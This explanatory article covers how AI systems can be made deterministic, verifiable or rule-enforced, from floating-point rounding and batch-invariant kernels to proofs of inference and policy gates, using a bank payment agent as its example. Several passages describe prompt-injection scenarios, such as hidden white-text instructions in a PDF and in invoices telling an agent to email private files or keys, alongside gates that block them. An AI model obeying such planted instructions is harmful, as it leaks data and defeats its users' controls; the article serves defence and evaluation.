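# Deterministic and verifiable AI systems: testing claims that behaviour is proved or enforced

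## What determinism, verification and enforcement mean for an AI system

Companies and researchers describe some AI systems as deterministic, verifiable or enforced by design. A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the stated inputs, including any random seed, are the same. It is verifiable if it comes with evidence that lets another party check a stated claim without taking the operator's word. A rule of behaviour is enforced if the system cannot break it while the stated assumptions hold, and an enforceability claim is a claim that a system's design guarantees such a rule. A system can have any one of these three properties without the others.

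Most of these systems are built around a large language model, so it helps to know first how one processes a prompt.

### From prompt to reply

A language model is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, and the operator keeps them as a file. Inference means running the trained model on an input to produce an output.

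The formula works on numbers, so software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models. The open model Qwen2.5-32B has a vocabulary of 152,064 entries, and its 64 layers of arithmetic use the sequence of tokens to calculate a score for every entry. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until it reaches a special stop token or a maximum length. A 300-word reply takes about 400 or 500 rounds. Often the operator also adds its own text, called a system prompt, which the user never sees, before the user's text.

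Picking the token is the step where chance comes in. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. Take three candidate tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 they get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 the leader rises to 87%, and at temperature 2 it drops to 51%. The formula has no value at temperature 0, so engineers define that setting to mean "always take the highest score", which they call greedy decoding. Other settings drop unlikely tokens before the draw. In an example from Google Cloud's documentation, a "top-P" of 0.5 applied to tokens with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 leaves only the first two in play.

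To sample a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number and picks the token whose segment contains it. With the temperature-1 figures above, 0.70 picks the second token. The random number comes from a generator that starts from a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers every time, so sampling does not rule out determinism. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how users of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, can attach a seed to each request and get repeatable output at temperatures above 0.

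### What counts as an input

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but providers do not guarantee that it is deterministic. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs across calls even at temperature 0. Google Cloud calls such responses "mostly deterministic" and promises only a best effort when the user fixes the seed. Their documentation contradicts TDWI (2026), a training organisation for data professionals, which tells its readers that the same input produces the same output every time at temperature zero.

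The same prompt can produce different outputs because a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the arithmetic rounds. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change a token, which then affects every token after it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the same service can therefore be deterministic for its operator but not for a single user. The server returns exactly the same outputs when given exactly the same set of requests, but a user doesn't control the other users' requests or think of them as an input. A claim of determinism therefore has no definite meaning without a list of what counts as an input.

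Users also cannot always choose the settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs callers of those models to leave out temperature, top-P and top-K, and some values return an error.

### Why none of the three implies another

A medical chatbot might give a lethal figure when someone asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. If its engineers hold the weights, seed, software and batch size constant, it will give the same lethal figure every time. The chatbot is then deterministic, but no rule prevents the answer, and a remote patient still cannot tell which model is running. This repeatability does not make the chatbot safer, though it lets an investigator reproduce the failure.

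Suppose a provider publishes a fixed reference to a badly trained model and attaches to each reply a proof that this model produced it. The replies are verifiable but still bad, and they need not be repeatable either. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a proof for ordinary, unmodified serving in which the checker accepts any computation within a stated rounding tolerance, so two runs that differ in their last digits can both pass.

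A third case is an AI agent that drafts payments using a model set to a high temperature, so ten requests for the same payment may produce ten different drafts. An ordinary program between the agent and the bank refuses any payment above €500. This enforces the limit even though the model's output is random, as long as the agent has no other route to the bank and nobody has tampered with the program. However, a customer who has seen only the company's brochure has no evidence that the program exists.

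### Provers, verifiers and what they rely on

A client who sends a prompt to a hosted model "receives text and nothing else" (Solberg, *Sable*, 2026). The client cannot see whether the provider used a smaller model, stored the weights at lower precision than advertised or cut the answer short, and some of these changes save the provider money. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) contrasts this with meeting a friend in person, whom one can see, hear and shake by the hand. Judging from the text alone is unreliable, even when the text is good. A receipt signed by the provider does not help much because, as Song points out, it comes from the party that might be cheating.

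In cryptography, a prover produces evidence about a computation and a verifier checks it. Suppose, for example, that Anna, the prover, says she can tell tap water from bottled water, and Ben, the verifier, doubts it. Ben tosses a coin out of her sight to decide which water to pour, pours it where she can't see, and asks her which it is. He repeats this twenty times.

If Anna has the ability, she passes. This is called completeness, which means that an honest prover can get a true statement accepted. If she is guessing, she passes with probability 1 in 2²⁰, just under one in a million. A proof has soundness when the chance of accepting a false statement is negligible. Ben is convinced without learning anything about how she does it, and this property is called zero knowledge.

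Song's target for completeness is the same as Anna's number, a failure rate of at most 2⁻²⁰ per response for an honest service. For soundness, Solberg calculates that a cheat has at most a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of passing any one of the verifier's random challenges by luck, roughly the odds of correctly calling 103 coin tosses in a row. The overall risk grows with the number of attempts the cheat can make. Zero knowledge matters most to companies that keep their weights secret. Solberg's system lacks it, and by his calculation about 19,000 proofs would give a client enough information to reconstruct every weight. He therefore offers the system for models whose weights are already public.

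A proof that a particular model produced a reply must also identify that model. It can do so with a commitment, a short published value calculated from the model's weights. The provider can publish this value without revealing the weights, and in practice nobody can find different weights that match it. A commitment alone shows very little, since a provider could publish the value for one model and serve another, but a later proof can use it to show that the reply came from the committed model. Solberg requires verifiers to take the value from a public registry and never from the server they are checking.

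The specification is the exact statement that a proof or check is about. A lock specified only to open with the tenant's key meets that specification even if it opens with every key. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a method for proving samples of a model's computation, distinguishes whether the mathematical encoding captures the model people have in mind from whether a cheat could prove a false statement within that encoding. Running the system on honest examples answers neither question. The method's designers report a gap on the first question, because their encoding allows some approximation and they have not proved that every computation it allows gives the same tokens.

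Every guarantee depends on some things working correctly, and the complete list of them is the trusted computing base. For a safe-deposit box, the list includes the lock, the walls and the clerk with the second key. "Trusted" means only that the guarantee relies on these things, so a shorter list is better. For evidence that comes from special hardware, Song's list includes the chip vendor's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to indirect leaks. Cryptographic proofs shorten the list but don't eliminate it. Besides the mathematics and the checking program, Solberg's verifier relies on the registry, its own conversion of text into tokens and a random number it chose for the request.

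### One run or every input

Everything a proof of inference can establish concerns a single run. With *W* for the weights, *x* for the prompt, *r* for the random seed and *y* for the reply, the claim in its simplest form is

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

that is, this output came from this computation. It contains nothing about whether *y* is true, lawful or harmless.

Real claims about a run have more conditions. Song's claim is that the provider holds a record of a computation consistent with the committed model and its settings, that this computation generated the visible reply, and that the shares of out-of-tolerance computation and of wrongly sampled tokens are both below public thresholds, which default to one half. Song openly states that a provider could therefore replace just under half the tokens of every response and still pass. He chose the default to catch crude cheating, such as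 sending the whole request to a cheaper model, and a stricter threshold takes more work to prove. The guarantee also does not cover whether anything the model read from an outside tool, such as a search engine, is true.

Verifying a property is a different undertaking. The claim now covers every allowed input:

for all *x* in *X* and all *r*: *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*) is not in *B*

where *X* is the set of allowed inputs and *B* the set of forbidden outputs. One run can refute such a claim. No feasible number of runs can establish it for a language model, because with a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens there are more than 10⁵¹ different prompts of only ten tokens. Someone has to reason about all of the inputs at once, and has to write down *X* and *B* exactly beforehand. That is easy enough for "a payment above €500". For "harmful advice" nobody has an agreed definition that a computer could check.

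The two kinds of claim can support each other. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) considers a provider that gets a safety-trained model certified and is then tempted to serve a variant that refuses fewer requests. A proof of each run would expose the switch. Users still rely entirely on the certifier for the finding that the certified model is safe, and if the certifier was wrong, the proofs will correctly show that users are getting the certified model even though it is unsafe. Conversely, a property proved for one set of weights is of no use to a customer whose provider runs a different set.

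Enforcement from outside the model avoids part of the difficulty. The program that stops large payments makes a property hold for the whole system whatever the model writes, so an inspector can examine that program and the ways to bypass it instead of the model's billions of weights. However, such a program can apply only rules about things it can check, such as an amount, a recipient or a file name.

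### Five kinds of evidence

For a claim about one run, a customer or auditor may meet three kinds of evidence:

- Re-execution: another party that has the weights runs the same input again and compares the results.
- Cryptographic proof: the provider supplies a mathematical proof of the computation, which a verifier can check without repeating it and, in most designs, without having the weights.
- Hardware attestation: a chip signs a report that identifies the code loaded in a part of the machine closed to the machine's own operator.

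Two more bear on properties:

- Formal verification of a network: an analyst proves mathematically that no input in a defined set leads the network to a forbidden output.
- A policy gate: ordinary software outside the model, like the payment program, allows or blocks each action by fixed rules.

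## Turning a claim into statements that can be tested

An evaluator can't choose among these kinds of evidence without knowing what the evidence has to support. "Our agent is verifiably safe" is too vague to be true or false. Any evaluation therefore starts by rewriting the claim until it settles six things:

- Computation: which model, software and connected systems the claim is about.
- Property: what the vendor says is true of them.
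- Range: one run, every run in some period, or every possible input.
- Adversary: who might try to make the claim false, and what that person can do.
- Assumptions: what else has to hold.
- Checker: who can test the claim, and with what access.

A testable statement should name the adversary, which is easy to forget. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use, and finds that commercial technology exists for fifteen of them. But that readiness applies only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. None of the twenty is adequate against a state-level deployer.

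### A payment agent

Suppose a bank buys an AI agent that reads invoices and drafts payments. The vendor makes three claims: the approved model answers every request (an identity claim), the agent behaves deterministically (a repeatability claim), and no payment above €10,000 goes out without human approval (a rule claim). Each claim needs to be tested separately.

| | Identity | Repeatability | Rule |
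|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | The model run behind each reply | The whole agent, from invoice to draft | The agent, the approval step and every route to the payment network |
| Property | The approved weights, system prompt and settings produced the reply | Equal inputs give the same draft, character for character | No transfer above €10,000 goes out unless a named employee approved its amount and payee |
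| Range | Every run during the contract | Every pair of runs with equal inputs | Every possible input and model output |
| Adversary | The vendor, who could save money with a cheaper model | Nobody; ordinary server load is the threat | A fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice, or a dishonest employee |
| Assumptions | The bank holds the right commitment to the weights | The list of inputs is complete | The agent has no other route to the network, and nobody can forge an approval |
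| Checker | The bank, if evidence comes with each reply | Anyone who can set every listed input | The bank, from its own ledger, for past payments; for future ones, someone who can inspect the software and the routes |
| What would refute it | One reply that came from anything else | Two runs with equal inputs and different drafts | One transfer above €10,000 without a matching approval |

If the bank has the weights, it can test the identity claim by running a request again, but a different result could mean either that the vendor used another model or that the agent isn't repeatable. So the bank has to settle the repeatability claim first, or agree with the vendor on how much difference is acceptable. If a reply has no proof, the identity claim is unsupported for that reply but not refuted, and the contract should state how many unsupported replies the bank will accept.

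When two drafts differ, the vendor can always answer that something else had changed, such as the server's load or an exchange rate. If it was not on the list of inputs, the claim was false as written. The vendor may add it to the list, but each addition narrows the claim and may leave the bank unable to test it. It helps when a vendor names such conditions at the start. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), for example, specifies that the operator of its re-execution service runs the model on a fixed type of graphics chip.

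The bank should also ask which part of the system is deterministic. *Phionyx* (2026), which describes a "deterministic AI runtime", applies the word to the control layer around the model and treats the model's own outputs like noisy sensor readings. A buyer therefore can't expect identical drafts from such a product.

The rule claim includes a number, but the bank still has to decide whether two payments of €6,000 to one supplier on the same afternoon break the rule, which exchange rate applies to dollars, and whether an approval remains valid if the account number changes. An employee who clicks "yes" on a summary written by the model may not be approving the payment that goes out. A year without violations in the ledger does not establish the claim either, since the agent may never have received a hostile invoice.

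### Agreeing beforehand on what counts as failure

It's best to settle what would refute a claim before anyone knows the result. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that building AI to provably satisfy human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of such approaches. It is hard to think of an observation that would soon refute either position. But *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) includes in its list of useful projects a small one that somebody could fail at: a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick.

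Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offered in the comments to bet against the lock. Another commenter accepted, staking $1,000 against his $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, at the end of 2026, no formally verified design rules out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three matching copies exist. He also wins if somebody picks the lock. The other commenter wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick it by the end of 2027 and failed. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, the lockpickers can study it in advance, and an agreed arbiter settles disputes. The other commenter later put their own chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

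Even with all these terms, the meaning of "pick" was unclear. One commenter asked whether using an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as picking. Omohundro agreed that the definition matters and replied that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. The bank and its vendor likewise need to agree on who may attack the agent, by what means, until when, and who decides whether an attack succeeded.

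### Labelling each part of a claim

Each of the bank's claims will rest on a mixture of proofs, tests and guesses. In the FlashProve-Next preprint, Song attaches one of seven tags to every technical claim. They carry over easily to the payment agent:

- Definition: a choice of meaning. "Transfers to one payee within 24 hours count as one payment."
- Paper proof: a mathematical argument for people to read. "If the gate sees every transfer, nobody can evade the limit by splitting a payment within 24 hours."
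- Machine-checked proof: an argument whose every step a program such as Lean has checked. "The gate's code blocks every amount above €10,000 that has no approval."
- Assumption: "The payment network accepts instructions only from the gate."
- Measurement: "On the vendor's test server, 5,000 repeated requests gave identical drafts."
- Estimate: a calculation from other measurements. "At the bank's volume, the gate will add two milliseconds per payment."
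- Open: "Nobody has established whether a thief with an employee's phone could approve a payment."

Song's measurement tag also names the model and the machine, and the tag for a machine-checked proof names the theorem, so a reader can look them up. The preprint identifies specific weaknesses too. For example, it lists part of the zero-knowledge argument for its newest prover as open.

Labels like these make it harder to mistake strong evidence for one part of a system for evidence about the rest. A machine-checked gate gives little protection if payments can reach the network another way, and the claim that no other way exists remains an assumption until someone inspects the routes. But authors choose their own labels, so an evaluator has to check those too.

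### Proofs of something else

A vendor can call an agent "formally verified" without saying what was proved. The proof might show only that the gate's program never crashes, which is useful but unrelated to the €10,000 rule. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, each of which is hard to connect to the next. For the bank, these are "large payments need approval", a formula about an amount field, the gate's code, and money leaving an account. The forum post *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) stresses that proofs of software correctness connect only the code and the formula.

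Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes a gate for financial agents, a case close to the bank's, and promises "cryptographic-level compliance certainty". Compliance officers write rules in English, an AI model called Aristotle translates them into Lean, and the gate allows an action only if Lean can prove that it satisfies the translated rules. The certainty therefore does not extend to the translation. One sample rule forbids trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital. This limit could apply to each trade or to the day's total, and Lean would accept either version. If Aristotle translated the rule as a per-trade limit, the gate would allow ten trades of 9% each in one day.

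Rashie calls the translation the system's primary vulnerability, and plans to measure its error rate by comparing the gate's verdicts with human compliance reviews. The design also confines the agent's code to a sandbox. This protects the computer, but it wouldn't stop a wrongly approved trade, because approved trades are meant to leave the sandbox. The advertised checking time of 5 microseconds comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access rules, so it is only an estimate for this gate.

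A forum post, *Can we align AI by governing the numbers it pushes* (2026), has a similar gap between slogan and guarantee. Its author, a graduate student, is building Numerail, a program that compares an agent's proposed numbers with fixed limits. The author hopes for AI that "mathematically cannot do the wrong thing", but the guarantee given later in the post is that any action Numerail passes is safe according to the policy. Numerail can also replace a proposal outside the limits with the nearest permitted one and execute that. At the bank, this might turn a €12,000 invoice into a €10,000 payment, which obeys the limit but pays the supplier the wrong amount. To their credit, the author asks readers for help in not exaggerating what the system does.

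### Tolerances and percentages

Sometimes a definition contains a tolerance that the advertised claim leaves out. Song's default tolerance, for example, is just under half the tokens. An account number takes up perhaps a dozen tokens of a payment draft, so a vendor could change the payee and stay well within that tolerance. Song says FlashProve-Next does not protect against small tampering with the output, but a bank that had heard only the word "verified" would not know this.

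A test result can also contradict the claim it is meant to support. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) separates the model from the process that carries out its actions and puts a validator between them. Fokou writes that a fully compromised agent "cannot cause any harmful effect" on the host computer. He tested this by sending 280 attacks straight to the validator, as if someone had already taken over the model. The default configuration blocked 98.9% of them. About three got through, and each is a counterexample to his claim.

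The strictest configuration blocked all 280 attacks. If those attacks were a random sample, that result would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, and real attackers don't choose their attacks at random. If its trusted components work, the design can guarantee that no action runs without passing the validator. Whether the validator detects harm has to be measured, because beyond its fixed rules it relies on trained classifiers, a second language model and, finally, a person. Fokou accepts that no security system is infallible, and the design saves the affected data before destructive actions so that users can restore it.

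### A theorem whose premise does the work

An assumption that contains the conclusion is harder to notice, because the reasoning is valid. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes an architecture called Trinity for agents in scientific work. It starts from a real weakness, which is that the model receives instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens and has no reliable way to distinguish their sources. For example, a researcher asks an agent to summarise some papers, and one of them contains an instruction in invisible white text to send out private files.

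Trinity treats the model as untrusted. The model can only propose actions from a finite list. An ordinary program, the gate, allows or denies each one, and a trusted adapter carries out the allowed actions. Security labels follow the data, and the component that reads outside documents has no access to privileged tools. Trinity's guarantee allows for an adversary who can plant or alter documents, web pages and emails, but it holds only if the gate remains intact.

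The central theorem is that no sequence of model outputs can make a denied action run if the gate is correctly implemented, deterministic, free of language models and in control of every action. This follows almost immediately from the premise, because nothing runs without the gate's permission and a correct gate refuses whatever the policy denies. Bhattarai and Vu give no proof and hardly need one. The theorem is still useful because it reduces an evaluator's work to checking whether the gate is correct and whether every action passes through it. In Song's terms, though, both conditions are assumptions until someone examines an actual system.

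In Bhattarai and Vu's worked example, a PDF contains a hidden instruction to email a private login key, and the gate blocks the email because the key came from a confidential file. This works only if the "confidential" label stays attached when a language model turns the file into an email. If the software labels everything the model writes after reading such a file, it will block many harmless messages. If it labels less, a reworded secret may get out. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge the problem of excessive labelling and would add an explicit, logged step for releasing data. They also say that Trinity is not guaranteed to clean free text perfectly.

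A second theorem is meant to show that training alone can't rule out prompt injection. It states that some attacker-controlled text will, with non-zero probability, make the model treat data as an instruction. This condition is easy to meet, since ordinary sampling gives every token some probability unless a setting removes it. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that the theorem doesn't mean every deployment will be compromised. It is a reason to put a gate outside the model, but it doesn't estimate how often a well-trained model would fail without one.

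The Trinity paper also replies to several objections. One is that a finite list of actions is too restrictive. The paper answers that every useful deployment restricts its agent somehow, and that explicit limits are better than limits the model has to infer. The objection it takes most seriously is that good gates are too hard to design, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe. The paper concedes the difficulty and answers that Trinity only enforces policies that people write, so someone with permission to send email can still send harmful email.

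This reply is fair, but it makes the claim much narrower than "trustworthy". Bhattarai and Vu propose demanding tests, including zero forbidden tool calls on prompt-injection benchmarks and wrongful blocks below 5%, but report no results from them. Their argument supports the narrower claim that an attacker who controls only what an agent reads cannot make it take an action the written policy denies, provided every action passes through a correctly built gate.

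## Making a language model give the same output every time

Running a language model at temperature 0 removes the random draw, but not rounding differences such as those that come from processing many users' requests in one batch. A vendor therefore does not show that its payment agent is repeatable by stating that it runs at temperature 0.

### Why the order of addition matters

Language models mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a machine that keeps three digits adds 1000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1004, rounds this to 1000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Real formats work in binary, but the order of addition can change the total in the same way. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders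 and got 102 different totals, though the exact answer was zero.

Each token of a reply takes billions of additions, which a graphics chip (GPU) divides among many processors. Engineers call the programs that do this arithmetic kernels. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a kernel might add four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the server has only one request, two processors share the sum: one adds *a* and *b*, the other adds *c* and *d*, and the kernel combines the results. If the server has four requests, the processors have enough work without sharing a sum, so one processor adds all four of a request's numbers from left to right. If the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4, the three-digit machine gives 1010 for the lone request and 1000 for the same request in a batch of four.

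Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a request's scores generally depended on how many other users' requests were processed alongside it, but never found that the words in those requests affected the scores. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, point out that the lengths of those other requests matter too.

Races between processors are a common explanation for varying output but usually not the cause. In a race, processors finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is usually not the problem by running one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and getting exactly the same bits every time. Some systems do vary between repeated runs, however. Cankaya traced randomness to races in certain kernels for models whose weights are compressed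 to small integers. Qi and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with no other requests on an H100 chip and still got different replies to one prompt until they switched off the default attention software. A vendor that has removed the batch effect therefore still needs to test repeated runs on the machine it will use.

### From a rounding difference to a different reply

In Qi and colleagues' example, the replies diverged at step 280, where one token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, enough to swap the two leading tokens. That is the smallest change possible at that size in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in inference, because neighbouring values are 0.125 apart.

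Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often a model's top two candidate tokens nearly tie. Across 2.6 million tokens from three small models, the best token usually led by a wide margin, but at about 1% of positions its score was within 0.1 of the runner-up's, making it at most 11% more likely. Moving a model between GPU types in BF16 typically changed the gap between the two scores by 0.06. Such changes can flip which token ranks first. Making the arithmetic ten times more precise reduces these flips to about a tenth, but only exact agreement between the GPUs' results eliminates them.

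When one token in a reply changes, the rest usually changes too. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. The two replies to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no further matching stretch.

Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 experiment shows the combined effect. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 a thousand times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common complete reply appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. When the lab replaced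 the kernels with ones whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 replies were the same.

Both birthplaces are correct, and many such differences are harmless. They matter more when a model's output triggers an action. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required a call to a software function, and a change in the batch changed the call for two of them.

### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

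A batch-invariant kernel adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Operations that treat every number separately need no change. Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite the three that involve long sums:

- Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the sum of their squares. The new kernel always gives the whole list to one processor, which leaves some processors idle when there are few requests.
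- Matrix multiplication, which applies the weights, adds up thousands of products for each result. Standard libraries switch methods with the batch size and sometimes split the sum. The new kernel uses one method for every size, and is about 20% slower.
- Attention combines information from all the earlier tokens, so its sums grow with the text and one processor would take too long. A standard kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, but the number of parts depends on how much other work the chip has. The new kernel fixes the size of a part instead, which gives three of 256 and one of 232. It must also add in the same order whether the server has just read those tokens or stored them earlier.

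With the ordinary software on one GPU, Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, 62% longer than the ordinary software took.

SGLang's deterministic mode builds on these kernels. LMSYS reports that the mode takes 34% longer on average with the two faster attention kernels, ranging from 24% to 46% depending on the workload. In one test, ordinary mode gave 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while deterministic mode gave a single output. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

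Larger models can lose more throughput. Zhao and colleagues found that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another open-source serving program, cut throughput by up to 74% on models with hundreds of billions of weights. A request that needs a deterministic reply also slows the other requests in its batch. Gond and colleagues got 931 tokens a second from SGLang with eleven ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the eleven needed a deterministic reply.

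### Does "deterministic mode" mean deterministic?

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines what a deterministic mode should guarantee. For a fixed model and installation, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state must get bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both runs reach. The definition allows the server to change the batch, read a long prompt in pieces of different sizes, or reuse stored work from an earlier request.

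Qin and colleagues then varied each of these in vLLM and SGLang. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, every deterministic setting they tried in either program failed some comparisons of every kind, and vLLM's mode failed all 90 that changed the size of the pieces. They say these mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, and different scores often lead to the same token. Still, a test on one model is poor evidence about another, so the bank should ask for results on the model and settings it will use.

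Their own server, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof that it meets the definition. The main engine has about 14,000 lines of code and 65,000 lines of proof. The proof depends on the compiler, the chip and the hand-over between its two halves, and covers only one GPU. Vosti generates tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

### Cheaper determinism

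Most ordinary kernels process a request the same way regardless of its position in the batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape. Several 2026 systems rely on this to keep using the fast kernels.

Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 generates tokens the fast way but holds them back from the user until it has recalculated them, a few dozen at a time, in a batch of fixed shape. If a recalculated token differs from the original, the server keeps the recalculated one, discards everything after it and continues from there. Only requests that need determinism go through this check, so with one such request in eleven the server produced 911 tokens a second. When every request needed determinism, the server regenerated at most 11% of the tokens.

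CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests, 256 in their tests. It achieved 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits a busy server, but with a single user nearly all the computation goes to dummy requests, and CoRun becomes slower than batch-invariant kernels once the fixed size exceeds 64.

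BlockLock fixes the number of requests in a batch and the space each one takes up. Its faster version takes 0.5% to 0.8% longer than standard batching in PyTorch, a general-purpose machine-learning library. The output is no longer guaranteed to repeat if the operator changes the batch size. The overhead of batch-invariant kernels may also be falling. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek describes the overhead of those it built for its V4 models as minimal. A vendor that calls repeatability too expensive therefore needs to say which method it tried and how busy its servers are.

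### Different chips and different layouts

These methods assume that the type of GPU stays the same. Each generation of Nvidia chips has its own circuits for matrix multiplication, which round differently and in ways Nvidia has not officially documented. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of maths and science questions, using A100, L40S and H100 chips. With ordinary software at temperature 0, the share of questions that got different text on at least two of the chips ranged from 31% to 100%, depending on the model and question set.

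Their system, ReproFuse, gives up the chip's fastest circuits and uses its standard arithmetic, whose rounding is defined by an international standard. It also adds numbers in a fixed order. The results of the weight multiplications matched bit for bit on all three chips, and the complete replies matched in eleven of the twelve combinations. In the twelfth, the text differed for one question, but the final answer was the same. The difference arose because ReproFuse had not replaced the attention kernel. ReproFuse is 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, an earlier method that makes such differences rare but does not eliminate them.

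Operators also split large models across several GPUs, each of which calculates part of a sum. Changing the number of GPUs changes the order of addition, even if the kernels are batch-invariant. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B on competition maths problems with a fixed random seed. They tested twelve configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. Ordinary software gave twelve different outputs per problem, and batch-invariant kernels still gave about eight.

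The remedy is to add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on until one total remains. With eight numbers, two GPUs can each add four or four GPUs can each add two, but the same values are always combined at the same step. With this method, all twelve configurations gave the same output, and the total running time rose by 22% to 63%.

*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with less overhead. Integers add up to the same total in any order, so the paper's system, Unimatch, converts partial sums to integers before combining them. (Some proof systems require an integer model, which extends this idea to the entire network.) Where possible, Unimatch also has each GPU calculate complete results, so there are no partial sums to combine. Two differently arranged systems produced identical bits at 0.98 to 1.04 times the usual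 running time. Zhu and colleagues measured this while training models, and a server answering customers has a different workload.

### What has to stay the same

Anyone who wants to repeat a run has to reproduce, or have a record of, all of the following:

- Weights: the exact file, in the number format the operator actually used. Cankaya found that the number format affected results more than any other factor tested.
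- Software: the versions of the serving program, the maths libraries and the kernels. In Cankaya's tests on A100 chips, moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of Nvidia's CUDA software changed nothing, while moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.
- Hardware: the type of GPU, how many there are and how they share the model. The individual card doesn't matter. A100s from two cloud companies gave identical results.
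- Batch: its size at every step, unless the software makes results independent of it.
- Sampling: the temperature, the other settings and the seed. The software must also attach the random numbers to the request and not to its position in the batch.
- Text: every token the model receives, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and anything the software inserts.
- Tool results: the exact content that came back from each search, database or price feed. A repeat run has to use the saved results, because a new query may return something else.

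A customer of a hosted model controls very little of this. If the bank's vendor calls another company's model, it can keep a promise of repeatability only if that company also fixes or records the first four items. Agents make repeatability harder because one invoice may involve dozens of model calls, and a difference in an early call can alter all the later ones.

### What repeatability is good for

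Engineers benefit most directly from repeatable output. If the agent drafts a wrong payment, they can run the same case again with more detailed logging, change one thing and see whether the error disappears. Without repeatability, they can't tell a successful repair from a lucky run. Determinism also removes noise from comparisons between models. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study of hosted models in which the best and worst scores on one task differed by up to 70% across supposedly deterministic runs.

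An auditor can use repeatable output to check a record. Suppose the bank says that the agent put the wrong account number on a payment, and the vendor says that an employee typed it in. If a rerun from the saved inputs produces the wrong number, the agent could have written it, and the employee looks less likely to be at fault. If the rerun produces the right number, either the agent's draft changed afterwards or the record is wrong. This settles the dispute only if neither side could have altered the saved inputs, since a vendor who can edit them can look for inputs that produce the result it wants. A rerun can also show whether a provider ran the promised model, if the person checking has the weights.

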